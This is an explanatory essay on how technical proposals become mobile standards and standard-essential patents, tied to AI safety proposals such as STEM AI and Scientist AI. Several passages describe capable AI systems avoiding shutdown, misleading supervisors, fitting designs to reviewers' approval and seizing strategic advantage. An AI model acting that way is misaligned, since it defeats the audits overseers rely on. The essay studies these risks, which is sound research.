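# Standard-essential patents and standards committees: can technical contributions alone lead to institutional power?

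## The question and the background it needs

A technical standard is a published specification that products must follow to claim conformity or work together. Engineers write standards in the committees of bodies such as ETSI, IEEE and ISO, and patents cover some of the techniques that go into them. A written proposal to a committee can therefore become something that a whole industry has to build and that one firm collects money for. In AI safety, some researchers have proposed systems that know science and engineering but nothing about people, partly because such systems would have difficulty manipulating anyone. Standards committees are relevant to that proposal because a purely technical document submitted to one can change what millions of people use and pay for.

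### From a speech coder to a royalty

Speech coding in mobile phones went through every stage of this process. By 1995 a research group at the Université de Sherbrooke in Quebec had developed a way of compressing speech called ACELP (algebraic code-excited linear prediction). A phone with ACELP models the speaker's throat and mouth as a filter and calculates the filter's settings about fifty times a second. It then searches a large codebook of pulse patterns for the one that comes closest to the recorded sound when passed through that filter. The phone transmits the settings and the pattern's number instead of the sound wave, and the receiving phone uses them with the same codebook to rebuild the sound.

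Two phones can do this only if they share the codebook and follow the same rules, so someone has to choose one method for all of them. For mobile networks, 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies, makes that choice. Its working group on codecs (matched coders and decoders) drew up a specification for AMR, a codec that uses ACELP, titled *Mandatory Speech Codec speech processing functions; AMR Speech Codec; General description* (1999). The group brought one version to a plenary meeting in Yokohama in April 1999 and the next to 3GPP's plenary in Miami that June. ETSI published the text as its own specification in January 2000. A phone that offers speech calls under these specifications has to include the codec.

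The Sherbrooke group followed it in 2001 with AMR-WB, which carries a wider range of the voice's frequencies. Cardwell (2009) reported in *Phone calls clear as a bell* that AMR-WB had also become a world standard and that its owners were licensing it for a new generation of phones. VoiceAge, the company that markets the group's work, describes AMR-WB as the mandatory wideband codec in 3GPP's specifications and offers it through a patent pool, a single licence to the patents of several owners. Cardwell put the university's royalties from ACELP at a reported $100 million. Université de Sherbrooke's *ACELP Technology* later gave a figure of $225 million, which includes dividends and research funding as well as royalties. According to the same page, more than 95 percent of the world's mobile phones use ACELP.

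Owners of patents on mobile standards commonly charge a royalty on each phone. Qualcomm, a chip maker whose patents cover much more than speech, charged Apple $7.50 per handset, according to *Why a Non-Discriminatory Royalty Surcharge Is Not Chip-Neutral* (2026). Other phone makers typically paid a percentage of the handset's price, such as 5 percent on 3G models, up to a cap of $20. Owners can also transfer the right to collect royalties. In 2018 VoiceAge agreed to assign its patents on a later codec, EVS, to a new affiliate of the investment firm Fortress, according to *VoiceAge enters strategic transaction* (2018), an announcement by VoiceAge's law firm, Fasken.

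### Standards bodies and patents

Standards bodies differ mainly in who may take part. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit association whose members, many of them companies, write telecommunications standards. ETSI and its counterparts in North America and Asia formed 3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, so that they would all adopt the same third-generation mobile standard, according to *Exploring the Complicated Relationship Between Patents and Standards* (2021). Companies take part in 3GPP by joining one of these partner bodies. Its work is based on contributions, which are written technical proposals that companies submit to its committees. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) describes three main groups, for the radio network, for services and system design, and for the core network and terminals.

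The IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is a professional association whose standards include Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The members of ISO (International Organization for Standardization) are national standards bodies, one for each country, and its standards range from screw threads to management systems. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) writes the internet's protocols. It has no formal membership, and people take part as individuals.

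A patent is a right that a state grants over an invention for a limited time, in most countries twenty years from the application. The owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention, and can therefore charge them for permission, called a licence. The owner need not be the inventor or manufacture anything, and can sell the patent like other property.

A standard-essential patent (SEP) is one that anyone implementing the standard without a licence must infringe. Firms in 3GPP license such patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms (*Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies*, 2024). But a firm can claim that its patent is essential without having attended any standards meetings. The American firm InterDigital took no part in writing GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, but later claimed that its patents were essential to it.

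### Three forms of institutional power

Institutional power is the ability to change what others must do or pay, through rules, rights or offices that institutions uphold. In standards work it takes three forms, and one person or firm seldom holds all three.

A design can become part of a rule. Every manufacturer that follows the AMR specification has to use the method in it, even if it would have preferred another, and this would be true even if nobody had patented any part of the specification. The designer may gain only a reputation, and does not keep control of the design. 3GPP lists the specification as under change control, so any change has to go through the responsible group's formal procedure.

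A patent gives its owner a legal right that courts can enforce. If a phone maker will not pay, the owner can sue, and a judge can award damages or in some cases order sales to stop. This power comes with ownership, so an investor who knows nothing about speech coding can hold it.

The remaining form is an office that controls an agenda. A chair influences what a meeting discusses and when. A rapporteur, the member responsible for a work item or for drafting its text, writes the wording that everyone else reacts to. Individual people hold these offices, which they must win and can lose.

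In the speech-coding case, the inventors worked in Sherbrooke, 3GPP's listed rapporteur for the AMR specification works for Ericsson, and the patents on a later codec went to an affiliate of an investment firm. Anyone asking whether good engineering leads to power therefore needs to specify which form of power, and whose.

### Why leave people out of an AI system?

The proposals to confine AI to technical subjects start from a common worry in AI safety that a capable system pursuing almost any goal might find it useful to gather resources, avoid shutdown and mislead its supervisors. Misleading people is much easier with a good model of how they think. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the general case for building advanced systems without human models, meaning representations of what people approve of, or of how they think and behave.

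Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose engineers ask a very capable system to design the mass transit network for a new city. They first test it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with persuasive evidence. The engineers must then decide whether to use it for the real city. If the system has no model of people, a design's looking good is decent evidence that it is good, because the system had information about transit but none about what impresses reviewers. If it does model people, it may have fitted the design to the reviewers' approval, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the more mutual information there is between a system's output and the human judgement used to check it, the less independent the check is. They compare a student who has learned the material with one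 who has practised on past tests.

A standards committee does roughly this kind of audit. Its members read a proposal, look at the simulation results and decide whether the method is good enough. They would have more reason to trust a proposal if its author did not know what committees like.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that removing the human model does not eliminate the problem. If people reject odd-looking designs and then adjust the system, the process drifts over many rounds towards designs that get past them. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts between versions of a system, not within the system's own search. It still deserves attention in standards work, because committees choose among proposals. The general term is outside selection, which means the choice by people or committees of which of a system's designs are kept, adopted or used in later training.

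Their other reasons concern what happens when something goes wrong. A faulty system that has detailed information about human preferences can fail in worse ways than one that has information only about puzzles. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write. A system that encodes human values accurately also gives a hostile party something to threaten. Detailed models of people might be conscious and capable of suffering, or might contain goal-seeking parts that nobody intended, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk of such parts is small.

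They do not present the case as decisive. A useful task is hard to specify without referring to what people want, and even an abstract puzzle reflects something about whoever made it.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to inspect its internal workings and make sure it was not reasoning about anything beyond these problems.

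He thinks a model that pursued its training objective perfectly would probably be unsafe, because even the best possible problem-solver would have reasons to gain resources at people's expense. The hope is that training never produces such a model in practice, and that this is easier to ensure if the model does not model humans. Confinement alone does not guarantee safety, since a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still build other models that look outside. He is more positive about usefulness, because work on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic gains without any knowledge of people. But STEM AI could not help align other AI systems with human wishes, as that work requires thinking about humans.

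Hubinger also expects the designs to give somebody power. He suggests that the gains could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which could then support work on aligning other kinds of AI. The model would not need to have this advantage as a goal or represent it. He sees a danger that the same technology might make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

### Where such proposals stand

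Frontier AI development has moved toward the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, says to avoid. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading systems have gained in all three. It describes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as easy to control, with high intelligence in one domain and little autonomy or generality. It also warns that methods for withholding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

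The most relevant progress is in filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text on biological threats from the training data of language models, using a blocklist and then a small classifier on the documents it caught. According to the Singapore Consensus, this was more than ten times as resistant as post-training methods to later attempts to teach the model the missing material. Rathi and Radford later filtered single tokens (words or pieces of words), which did less damage to the abilities that developers want to keep, according to a summary in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). It is unclear whether any of this would work for knowledge of people, because people and organisations appear in nearly all human writing, including engineering papers, while biological weapons are a narrow topic. The Consensus also reports that researchers do not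 yet understand which capabilities data curation can remove.

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes something closer to STEM AI, an "Engineer AI" that designs devices and supplies safety proofs for conventional software to check. It would still need a model of the world to show that a device is safe there, and enough common ground with its user to discuss requirements. Establishing that common ground looks difficult without some model of the user.

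The best-known current proposal is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. They hold that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their design drops the goals and keeps the means to act very limited. The system would still have knowledge of people, because developers would train it to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company claims that its product is safe. The system treats this as evidence that the company made the claim, and leaves open whether the product is safe. A Scientist AI could presumably forecast a committee vote if asked.

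LawZero is developing the design. Bengio launched the organization in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or rule out someone building the predictor into an agent, and parts of the system so far exist only as requirements.

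### Two versions of the question

Here, a "restricted design system" means an AI system whose developers confine it to technical problems and build it to have no model of people, organisations or itself. STEM AI would be one if it worked as intended, but Scientist AI would not. The system's operator is the people or organisation that runs it, chooses its tasks and decides what happens to its designs.

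One version of the question is whether a restricted design system could itself gain institutional power by contributing designs to standards. For the power to be its own, the system would have to hold a right or an office, or be able to use its influence over a rule to get something further.

The other version of the question is whether the system's designs could give institutional power to someone else, without the system representing any institution. The person or firm that gains power might be the operator, a company that brings the proposal to a committee, or an investor who buys the patent ten years later.

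Both versions of the question suppose that the system has no model of institutions, meaning no information that lets it predict how committees, courts, firms or regulators will respond. Speech coding shows why the wording about institutions matters. ACELP came out of long study of human speech and hearing, and any coder of its kind contains a rough model of the human throat, so in a loose sense it models people. But it contains nothing about how 3GPP votes or what a court will order a phone maker to pay.

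## How a technical proposal becomes a standard, and when a standard becomes compulsory

A mobile standard starts as a company's written proposal. A working group negotiates the wording, a plenary meeting approves it, and ETSI and its counterparts publish it. At most of these steps, the proposer needs something besides engineering, such as allies or knowledge of what competitors will accept.

### Who may submit a proposal

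3GPP takes proposals from its members, which are organisations. The working procedures of 3GPP (2025), last amended in January 2026, require applicants to join a partner body and commit to contributing to the work. Guests can attend meetings and receive documents, but they cannot submit documents or join the discussion. Every delegate registers on behalf of one named member but need not be its employee, and can be an independent consultant. An inventor outside the membership has to join through an organisation or persuade a member to propose the idea.

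### The work item

When a member proposes a new feature, the feature first needs a work item, which is a short description of the task, its scope and schedule, and the specifications it will affect. 3GPP does not let a working group start substantial work until the responsible plenary has decided to take the feature on.

At least four members must support the proposal, and the work item records their names. 3GPP expects these members to help with the work. The proposal also names a rapporteur. Members then have until the end of the following month to object before 3GPP's coordination group adopts the item. If an item makes no progress for about six months, the plenary considers stopping it. Large features often begin as a study item, which produces a feasibility report instead of a specification. 6G was at this stage in 2026.

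The proposer therefore needs at least three other companies that want the same problem solved. TSDSI's *Achieving Leadership in Standards Enabling Organisational Frameworks* (2024), a presentation from 3GPP's Indian partner, puts building a prototype and finding supporters before writing the project proposal. TSDSI also expects the proposal to go through several meetings.

Timing also matters because 3GPP organizes its specifications into releases, each of which describes a complete mobile system and has a deadline. According to 3GPP's slides for newcomers (2024), groups give work items meeting time by priority and usually defer unfinished work to a later release. A company that proposes a sound design when the agenda is already full can lose a year or more.

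### The contribution and the meeting cycle

Once a work item exists, any member may contribute to it. Members can propose wording directly for a draft specification, but they have to submit a formal change request to alter an approved one. The chair circulates a draft agenda and the deadline for documents at least 21 days before each meeting.

Kang and Motohashi (2012), in *Determinants of Essential Intellectual Property Rights for Wireless Communications Standards*, describe the work around these meetings as a repeating cycle of four phases. Before a meeting, a company settles its strategy, writes its contributions and chooses its delegates. Competitors study any contributions that are uploaded early. The meeting usually lasts a week. Delegates argue for their proposals in the sessions, negotiate during the breaks, and can revise their contributions during the meeting. Afterwards they report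 to their colleagues and managers. Between meetings, planners draw up the next agenda and delegates talk privately with other companies by email, by teleconference or in person.

Kang and Motohashi consider the meeting and the interval the most important phases for a delegate. They quote work by Bekkers and colleagues, who found that small groups of people who know and respect each other make many of the smaller technical decisions. Delegates who talk with each other in these groups also get hints of what the next round of the standard will need, and can work on inventing it when they return home.

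Kang and Motohashi also explain why a delegate should bring several solutions to a problem. Other delegates may dislike a particular technique, or it may conflict with another proposal, and a delegate with only one design then has nothing else to offer. An engineer, or presumably a restricted design system, could produce the alternatives without knowing anything about the committee, but choosing which one to offer, and to whom, requires knowledge of the other companies.

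Delegates call talks outside the formal sessions "offline discussion", even when the talks take place in the same building. In its guidance for delegates to RAN1, the working group for the radio's physical layer, 3GPP asks them to find a compromise in these talks and be ready to decide by the second or third session. It adds that those who have not convinced the majority by then should not "fight endlessly" or take the dispute to the plenary unnecessarily.

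Most contributions do not enter the standard as written. 6GWorld's *6G in Dalian*, an attendee's account of the 2026 meetings there, mentions thousands of documents that ended as "Noted" and twenty companies bringing the same idea in slightly different forms. School of Specs' *How a 3GPP meeting decides, and the word it decides in* explains that "noted" means the group heard the document and no specific action follows. "Merged" means the group folded it into a joint document. A company that wants its method in the text may have to accept other companies' changes to it.

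### Consensus and votes

3GPP defines consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The group must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but the agreement need not be unanimous. A proposer therefore has to know which objections will persist and which objectors the group will regard as important.

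If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote. A proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass, not counting abstentions, so 30 votes against out of 100 are enough to block it. When a group has to choose between two options, the chair picks one for a yes-or-no vote and puts the other to a vote only if the first fails.

Each voting member has one vote. A corporate group with many member subsidiaries can cast at most 16 votes, with no more than eight through any one partner body. Members normally gain the right to vote at the second face-to-face meeting they attend, unless they missed three in a row between the two. They lose it if they later miss three in a row. A newcomer can therefore present a design at its first meeting but usually cannot vote on it then.

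Formal votes are rare. When a clear majority faces a small group of determined opponents, the chair can declare a working agreement, and work continues on the majority's approach. Opponents have until seven days before the next relevant meeting to challenge it. A challenge leads to a vote, and if the agreement gets less than 71 percent, the group must reverse every change it made under the agreement.

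The dispute over channel bandwidth in 6G shows how much companies prefer to avoid such a vote. According to Ofinno, a wireless research company, the group could not agree whether using a single 400 MHz carrier rather than two 200 MHz carriers together made a meaningful practical difference. Most device vendors considered 400 MHz infeasible for transmissions from the phone. A challenge took the working agreement to the plenary, where a vote would have forced companies to take public positions that might have hardened the disagreement. After a long debate, the plenary reached a compromise. It settled the bandwidth framework in Fukuoka in March 2026, as Ofinno reported after the following meeting. Although the dispute was about engineering, the solution also had to be acceptable to device makers and avoid making any company lose face.

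### From agreed text to publication

The rapporteur of a new specification writes the first draft and edits later ones under the working group's guidance. According to the detailed rules ETSI published in 2022, a draft goes to the plenary for information when the group estimates that it is at least 60 percent stable, and goes back for approval at about 80 percent.

The first draft usually sets a standard's architecture and terminology, and later contributions tend to modify it rather than replace it, according to *Standards Governance Structures*, a chapter written for lawyers who advise on standards. A company whose draft is ready when work begins therefore has an advantage over one that brings a better design six months later. 3GPP expects rapporteurs, who edit the drafts, to act impartially, which limits what a company can gain by having its own employee in that role.

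A change request should deal with one technical topic, because the plenary is meant to accept or reject it whole. Its author fills in a standard form with the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. If the change makes other specifications inconsistent, the author must also prepare matching changes to them, and 3GPP suggests doing so with colleagues in the other groups. This is easier for a large company with delegates in every group.

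The working group "agrees" a change request, and the plenary then "approves" it. School of Specs stresses the difference because a newcomer who reads "agreed" in a meeting report may think the matter is closed. Working groups can also make decisions by email between meetings, and silence during the decision period counts as agreement, so a company has to follow the emails if it wants to object in time.

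Once 3GPP freezes a release, it normally permits only essential corrections. A better method proposed after the freeze has to wait for the next release, and its proposer may then have to displace something other companies have already built. TSDSI notes that groups rarely reopen what they have agreed.

3GPP is not a legal entity. Its partner bodies convert the approved specifications into their own standards, and 3GPP urges them not to change the technical content. ETSI published AMR this way.

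Sangam (2019), in *Demystifying cellular patents and licensing Part 1*, reports that companies usually start designing products from the first published draft of a standard, and that most later contributions are corrections, some of them trivial. He regards a technology's inclusion as the industry's recognition that it is superior. Under the rules, however, inclusion shows only that enough members found the technology acceptable and that no important group kept objecting to it.

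### IEEE, ISO and the IETF

Standards bodies differ in whom a proposer has to convince. The table compares 3GPP with three others, using the operations manual of the IEEE's standards association, the ISO/IEC Directives and the IETF's procedural documents.

| Body | Who takes part | What counts as consensus | Voting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Organisations, mostly companies | No sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned | 71% of votes cast, if consensus fails |
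| IEEE | Individuals in most projects, organisations in others | Substantial agreement among the affected interests: more than a simple majority, not necessarily unanimity | 75% of the ballot group must respond, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve |
| ISO | National standards bodies, which send experts | Same definition as 3GPP | Two-thirds of participating members voting must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative |
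| IETF | Individuals, with no formal membership | "Rough consensus": the group has addressed every objection, though it need not have accepted each one | None in working groups; a steering group ballots on the finished document |

A company with a proposal for ISO starts with its own country's standards body. The proposal then needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must commit to taking an active part. ISO disregards negative votes on a draft standard that lack technical reasons, so opponents must put even commercial objections in technical terms.

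In the IEEE committee that develops the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, people earn votes by attending meetings. They vote as individuals, although most have employers with an interest in the result.

The IETF's rules require the least from a proposer beyond engineering work. Anyone can post a draft online without a sponsor or a fee, and working groups are supposed to judge objections on their substance, not on how many people raise them. One participant who finds a real flaw can hold up a popular design. Even so, a working group must adopt the draft, which requires people willing to spend time on it, and the group's chair then judges whether there is rough consensus.

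### Three senses of "mandatory"

3GPP put the word "mandatory" in the title of the AMR specification. People call standards mandatory in three senses, and a design can be mandatory in one sense but not the others.

In the narrowest sense of "compulsory", a requirement binds only those who claim to conform to the standard. Specifications usually mark such requirements with "shall". The AMR requirement binds phone makers who claim conformance, but a company that makes baby monitors can ignore it.

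The market can also make a standard unavoidable. A phone maker could design its own radio protocol, but its phones would have no network to connect to. The UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts and Issues* in a dispute between Apple and the patent owner Optis adds that technologies left out of a standard may well disappear from the market. Manufacturers then lose those alternatives. A committee cannot create this compulsion by vote, because it depends on what network operators install and what customers buy.

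Finally, the law can impose a standard or favour those who follow it.

### How law makes standards bind

The European Union mostly encourages the use of standards without making them compulsory. Legislation on products such as toys, machinery and radio equipment sets general requirements, and the European Commission asks ETSI or one of the other two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail in a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume the product satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

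A harmonised standard is formally voluntary, but ignoring it takes more time and money. A manufacturer that uses another method has to prove compliance itself. For some requirements on radio equipment, it must also use an outside assessor, known as a notified body, which it would not need if it followed the standard. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it.

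This legal effect is also why the EU regulates who makes decisions on standards. Since 2023, only delegates of national standards bodies have been able to take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The ETSI directives (2026) set out a separate procedure for these standards. A company that knows how to win support in 3GPP has to win over different voters for them.

The EU's harmonised standards for mobile phones cover matters such as transmitter power and stray emissions, but do not prescribe a speech codec. 3GPP's conformity requirements and the market, rather than EU law, made the AMR codec compulsory.

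In the United States, a federal agency can make a standard legally binding by incorporating it by reference, which means naming it in a regulation instead of reprinting it. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference. The standard then binds everyone the regulation covers, to the extent the regulation requires. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, uses the standard ANSI C63.19 in its rules on whether mobile phones work with hearing aids. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

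When a regulation incorporates a standard by reference, only the edition it names becomes law. If the committee later revises the standard, the old edition remains law until the agency amends the regulation. Until then, the regulation does not require methods added in the new edition, and a company whose method the committee removed may benefit from the old requirement for years.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds governments, so it affects manufacturers indirectly, through the regulations those governments write. It calls a voluntary document a "standard" and a compulsory one a "technical regulation". Article 2.4 requires a government that writes a technical regulation to base it on relevant international standards, where they exist or are nearly complete. The government can depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate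 aim, for instance because of its climate or a basic technological problem. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

Peru used this rule to challenge a European Communities regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species. An international food standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the European Communities should have based their regulation on the international standard, and that the standard counted even if the body that wrote it had not adopted it by consensus. A committee's text can therefore limit what a government may enact, even if that government did not support the text. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards qualify, so it is open to argument whether those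 of industry partnerships such as 3GPP do.

### An optional feature and an unused standard

Many standards contain optional features. A manufacturer may leave these out and still claim conformity, but must follow the standard's text if it includes them. In 3GPP's specifications, for example, a phone need not offer wideband speech, but one that does must support AMR-WB. A network operator could make the feature compulsory in practice, without any change to the standard, by refusing to sell phones that lack it. ETSI's patent policy counts options as part of a standard, as the UK Supreme Court document records, so the owner of a patent on an optional feature may still be able to claim that the patent is essential.

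A law can also make an optional part of a standard compulsory. 3GPP's specifications support satellite positioning but let manufacturers omit the receiver. Since March 2022, the EU has required new smartphones to include satellite positioning compatible with its Galileo system, so that emergency services can find callers. Engineers had worked out how a phone should report its position years before the EU introduced this requirement.

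A standard keeps its "shall" clauses even if nobody uses it. WiMAX, an IEEE technology, met the 4G requirements set by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. But operators chose 3GPP's LTE, and Sangam wrote in 2019 that WiMAX no longer existed. Anyone claiming conformity with WiMAX today would still have to meet every requirement in the text, but nobody has a reason to make that claim. Its designers succeeded in committee but gained no lasting power over what phone makers build.

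Legal support does not always get such a standard adopted. From August 1990, the US government required its agencies to specify networking protocols based on ISO's OSI standards when they bought new networks. Agencies and suppliers kept using the internet's protocols, which already worked and had many users. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

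## What makes a patent essential to a standard

A patent is essential to a standard only if it covers something the final text requires. A company can get its method into a standard and still have no essential patent, and whether its patent qualifies can depend on a few words in the patent or the standard.

A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what its owner can stop others from doing. A product normally infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists. The description and drawings help readers interpret the claims but give the owner no further rights.

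### ETSI's definition and IEEE's

Under ETSI's patent policy, a patent is essential if it is impossible "on technical (but not commercial) grounds" to make, sell or use equipment that complies with the standard without infringing the patent. Whoever judges this has to consider normal engineering practice and the technology generally available when the standard was set.

A patent is essential only if there is no other way to comply with the standard. Suppose a standard requires phones to generate a code that looks random, and a company has patented one way of generating it. *Overcoming inefficiencies in patent licensing* (Bekkers, Tur and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar case to show that the patent is not essential if another generator would also satisfy the standard. An assessor has to know what else engineers could have used, which may not appear in either the patent or the standard.

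ETSI excludes commercial grounds, so the existence of an alternative makes a patent non-essential even if nobody would pay for that alternative. If the only alternative to a patented generator added $30 to the cost of each phone, every manufacturer would use the patented one, but the patent would not be essential.

At IEEE it probably would be. Under the *Standards Board Bylaws* of IEEE's standards association (IEEE SA), a claim is essential if there was no "commercially and technically feasible" way to avoid it when IEEE approved the standard. IEEE applies the test to individual claims, so one patent can contain both essential and non-essential ones. It also excludes general technology that a product may need but the standard does not specify, such as chipmaking methods.

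ETSI's reference to the time of standardisation seems to mean that a patent remains essential even if someone discovers a workaround years later. Companies can dispute that reading, and according to ETSI's *Statement regarding IPR*, the organisation takes no position on how to interpret its policy. Under the policy, if every way of implementing a standard infringes somebody's patent, all those patents are essential. Without this rule, each would fail the test because the others offered a way around it.

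Owners do not always want their patents to be essential. The FRAND promise covers only essential patents, so an owner may be able to charge more for one that is very useful but not essential. In a US case about Wi-Fi, Innovatio accused device makers of infringing 444 patent claims. The device makers argued that all 444 were essential, while Innovatio agreed that only 276 were. The court sided with the device makers in 2013, as Bekkers, Henkel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Pilot Study for Essentiality Assessment of Standard Essential Patents*, a report for the European Commission.

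### A worked example

Imagine a standard for electricity meters that send their readings by radio, and a patent on a way to get readings through when reception is poor. Patent owners show that a patent is essential with a claim chart, which sets each part of a claim beside the matching part of the standard:

| Part of the claim | Sentence in the standard |
|---|---|
| A meter measures the strength of the signal from a base station, | The meter shall measure the strength of the base station's signal. |
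| compares the measurement with a threshold that the base station has sent, | The meter shall compare the measurement with the threshold that the base station has sent. |
| and sends its reading twice if the measurement is below the threshold. | If the measurement is below the threshold, the meter shall send its reading twice. |

Every meter that follows these three sentences does everything in the claim, so the patent is essential.

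Now suppose the committee decides that base stations should not use radio capacity to send thresholds. It changes the second sentence to require a fixed threshold, which the manufacturer stores in the meter. Meters still measure, compare and repeat, but they no longer use a threshold sent by the base station. The second part of the claim no longer matches the standard, so the patent is no longer essential, even though the committee has kept most of the invention.

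The reverse change would make the patent essential. If the draft had a fixed threshold, a delegate could propose that the base station send one instead, so that network operators could adjust it. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but adopting the proposal would also bring every compliant meter within the claim.

If the standard were vaguer and required only "a threshold", a manufacturer could comply by using a stored one, so the patent would not be essential. A manufacturer that chose to have the base station send the threshold would still infringe the patent.

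Finally, suppose the committee keeps the original text but changes the last "shall" to "may", so that sending the reading twice is optional. ETSI and IEEE both include optional features in their definitions, so the patent remains essential. But a manufacturer that leaves the feature out does not infringe the patent. The owner also has no claim against companies that make only base stations, because the patent covers what meters do.

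### Claims that change with the text

The patent can change as well as the standard. Patent offices often take years to examine an application, and the applicant can rewrite the claims during that time. The new claims keep the original filing date as long as the original application described what they cover.

In the meter example, the applicant may have mentioned in its description that the threshold could also be stored in the meter. When the committee switches to a stored threshold, the applicant can amend the second part of its claim to say only "a threshold". The claim then covers both versions, and the patent will be essential if the office grants it. If the description mentioned only thresholds sent by a base station, the applicant cannot add stored ones. Firms therefore have a reason to describe many variants in their first application.

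The best-known dispute about this practice involved Rambus, a designer of memory chips, and JEDEC, a standards body for the chip industry. As Bekkers, Tur and colleagues recount, the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2006 that Rambus had learned about a pending standard by taking part in JEDEC and then amended its patent applications to cover it. A federal appeals court set aside the Commission's order in 2008 because the Commission had not proved unlawful monopolisation. The case was about whether Rambus had deceived the other participants. Patent law generally allows an applicant to aim its claims at a competitor's product or a draft standard, if the original description supports them.

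A committee that wants to avoid a patent cannot easily tell what to avoid while the application is pending. Bekkers, Henkel and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine whether a patent is essential until the standard is final and the patent office has granted the patent. JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs*, a legal commentary, adds that an application cannot be essential under ETSI's definition, because nobody can infringe an application. Yet ETSI's policy includes applications among the rights members must disclose.

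### What firms disclose

ETSI requires its members to use reasonable endeavours to report essential patents "in a timely fashion". A member that submits a proposal must also point out, in good faith, any of its patents that might become essential if ETSI adopts the proposal. Members do not have to search their patent files. One report covers a whole patent family, meaning the patents and applications in different countries that stem from the same original filing. According to a document in 3GPP's archive, an ETSI group considered deadlines such as the submission of a proposal or the approval of a draft, but decided not to define "timely" because a definition would have changed the policy.

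Firms can declare patents in two ways. A specific declaration lists the patents. In a blanket declaration, the firm only states that it believes it has relevant patents, and other companies have to work out which ones. ETSI requires specific declarations, while IEEE, ISO and several other bodies also accept blanket ones.

Standards bodies record these declarations without checking them. IEEE takes no responsibility for determining whether a claim is essential, and prohibits participants from discussing the question in its technical meetings. Engineers may therefore choose between two methods without discussing whether a patent covers either.

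Checking would also be expensive. Patent pools, which need to make sure that the patents they license are essential, spend about €5,000 to €10,000 assessing one European patent. By 2020 firms had declared 297,557 patents to ETSI, in about 25,000 families. At the pools' prices, checking one patent from each family would have cost €125 million to €250 million.

Many declared patents are not essential, often for innocent reasons. A firm may declare a patent when it makes a proposal that the committee later rejects, or the patent office may narrow the claims before granting them. Firms also have reasons to declare too much. A court may refuse to enforce an essential patent that its owner failed to disclose, but there is no penalty for declaring one that turns out to be irrelevant. A long list can also help in licensing talks. Companies have told the European Commission that negotiators tend to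 presume a declared patent is essential, which leaves the implementer to show that it is not.

### How many declared patents are essential?

The most detailed estimates come from two court cases over mobile phone royalties decided in 2017, Unwired Planet v Huawei in London and TCL v Ericsson in California. One way to calculate a royalty starts from the owner's share of all the essential patents, so the parties paid experts to estimate the total. Bekkers, Henkel and colleagues collected the results.

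| Experts working for | Patent families examined | Time per family | Share judged essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (phone maker) | 7,077 declared for 4G | About 30 minutes | 35.8% |
| Unwired Planet (patent owner) | Samples of 38 and 30 from two large owners, for 4G | 5 to 6 hours | At most 15.9% for one owner and 9.4% for the other |
| TCL (phone maker) | A sample of 2,600, for 2G, 3G and 4G | About 20 minutes | 47.9% |

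The differences fit the interests of those who paid for the counts. A phone maker wants the total to be large, because the other side's patents are then a smaller share of it, and a patent owner wants it to be small. The experts' methods also affected the results. Huawei's experts counted a patent as essential unless they found a clear reason to exclude it. Unwired Planet's expert spent much longer on each patent family, but left out patents on optional features and used small samples. In a sample of 30, reclassifying one family changes the result by more than three percentage points.

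Neither judge accepted the experts' figures unchanged. In London, Mr Justice Birss chose a number roughly halfway between the two sides' totals, which implies that 26.2 percent of the families declared for 4G were essential. In California, Judge Selna found that TCL's assessors had not read the patents in full and had probably counted too many as essential. He reduced their figure for US patents from 44.5 to 39.4 percent. An appeals court later vacated his judgment because Ericsson had not had a jury trial, but it did not rule on the count.

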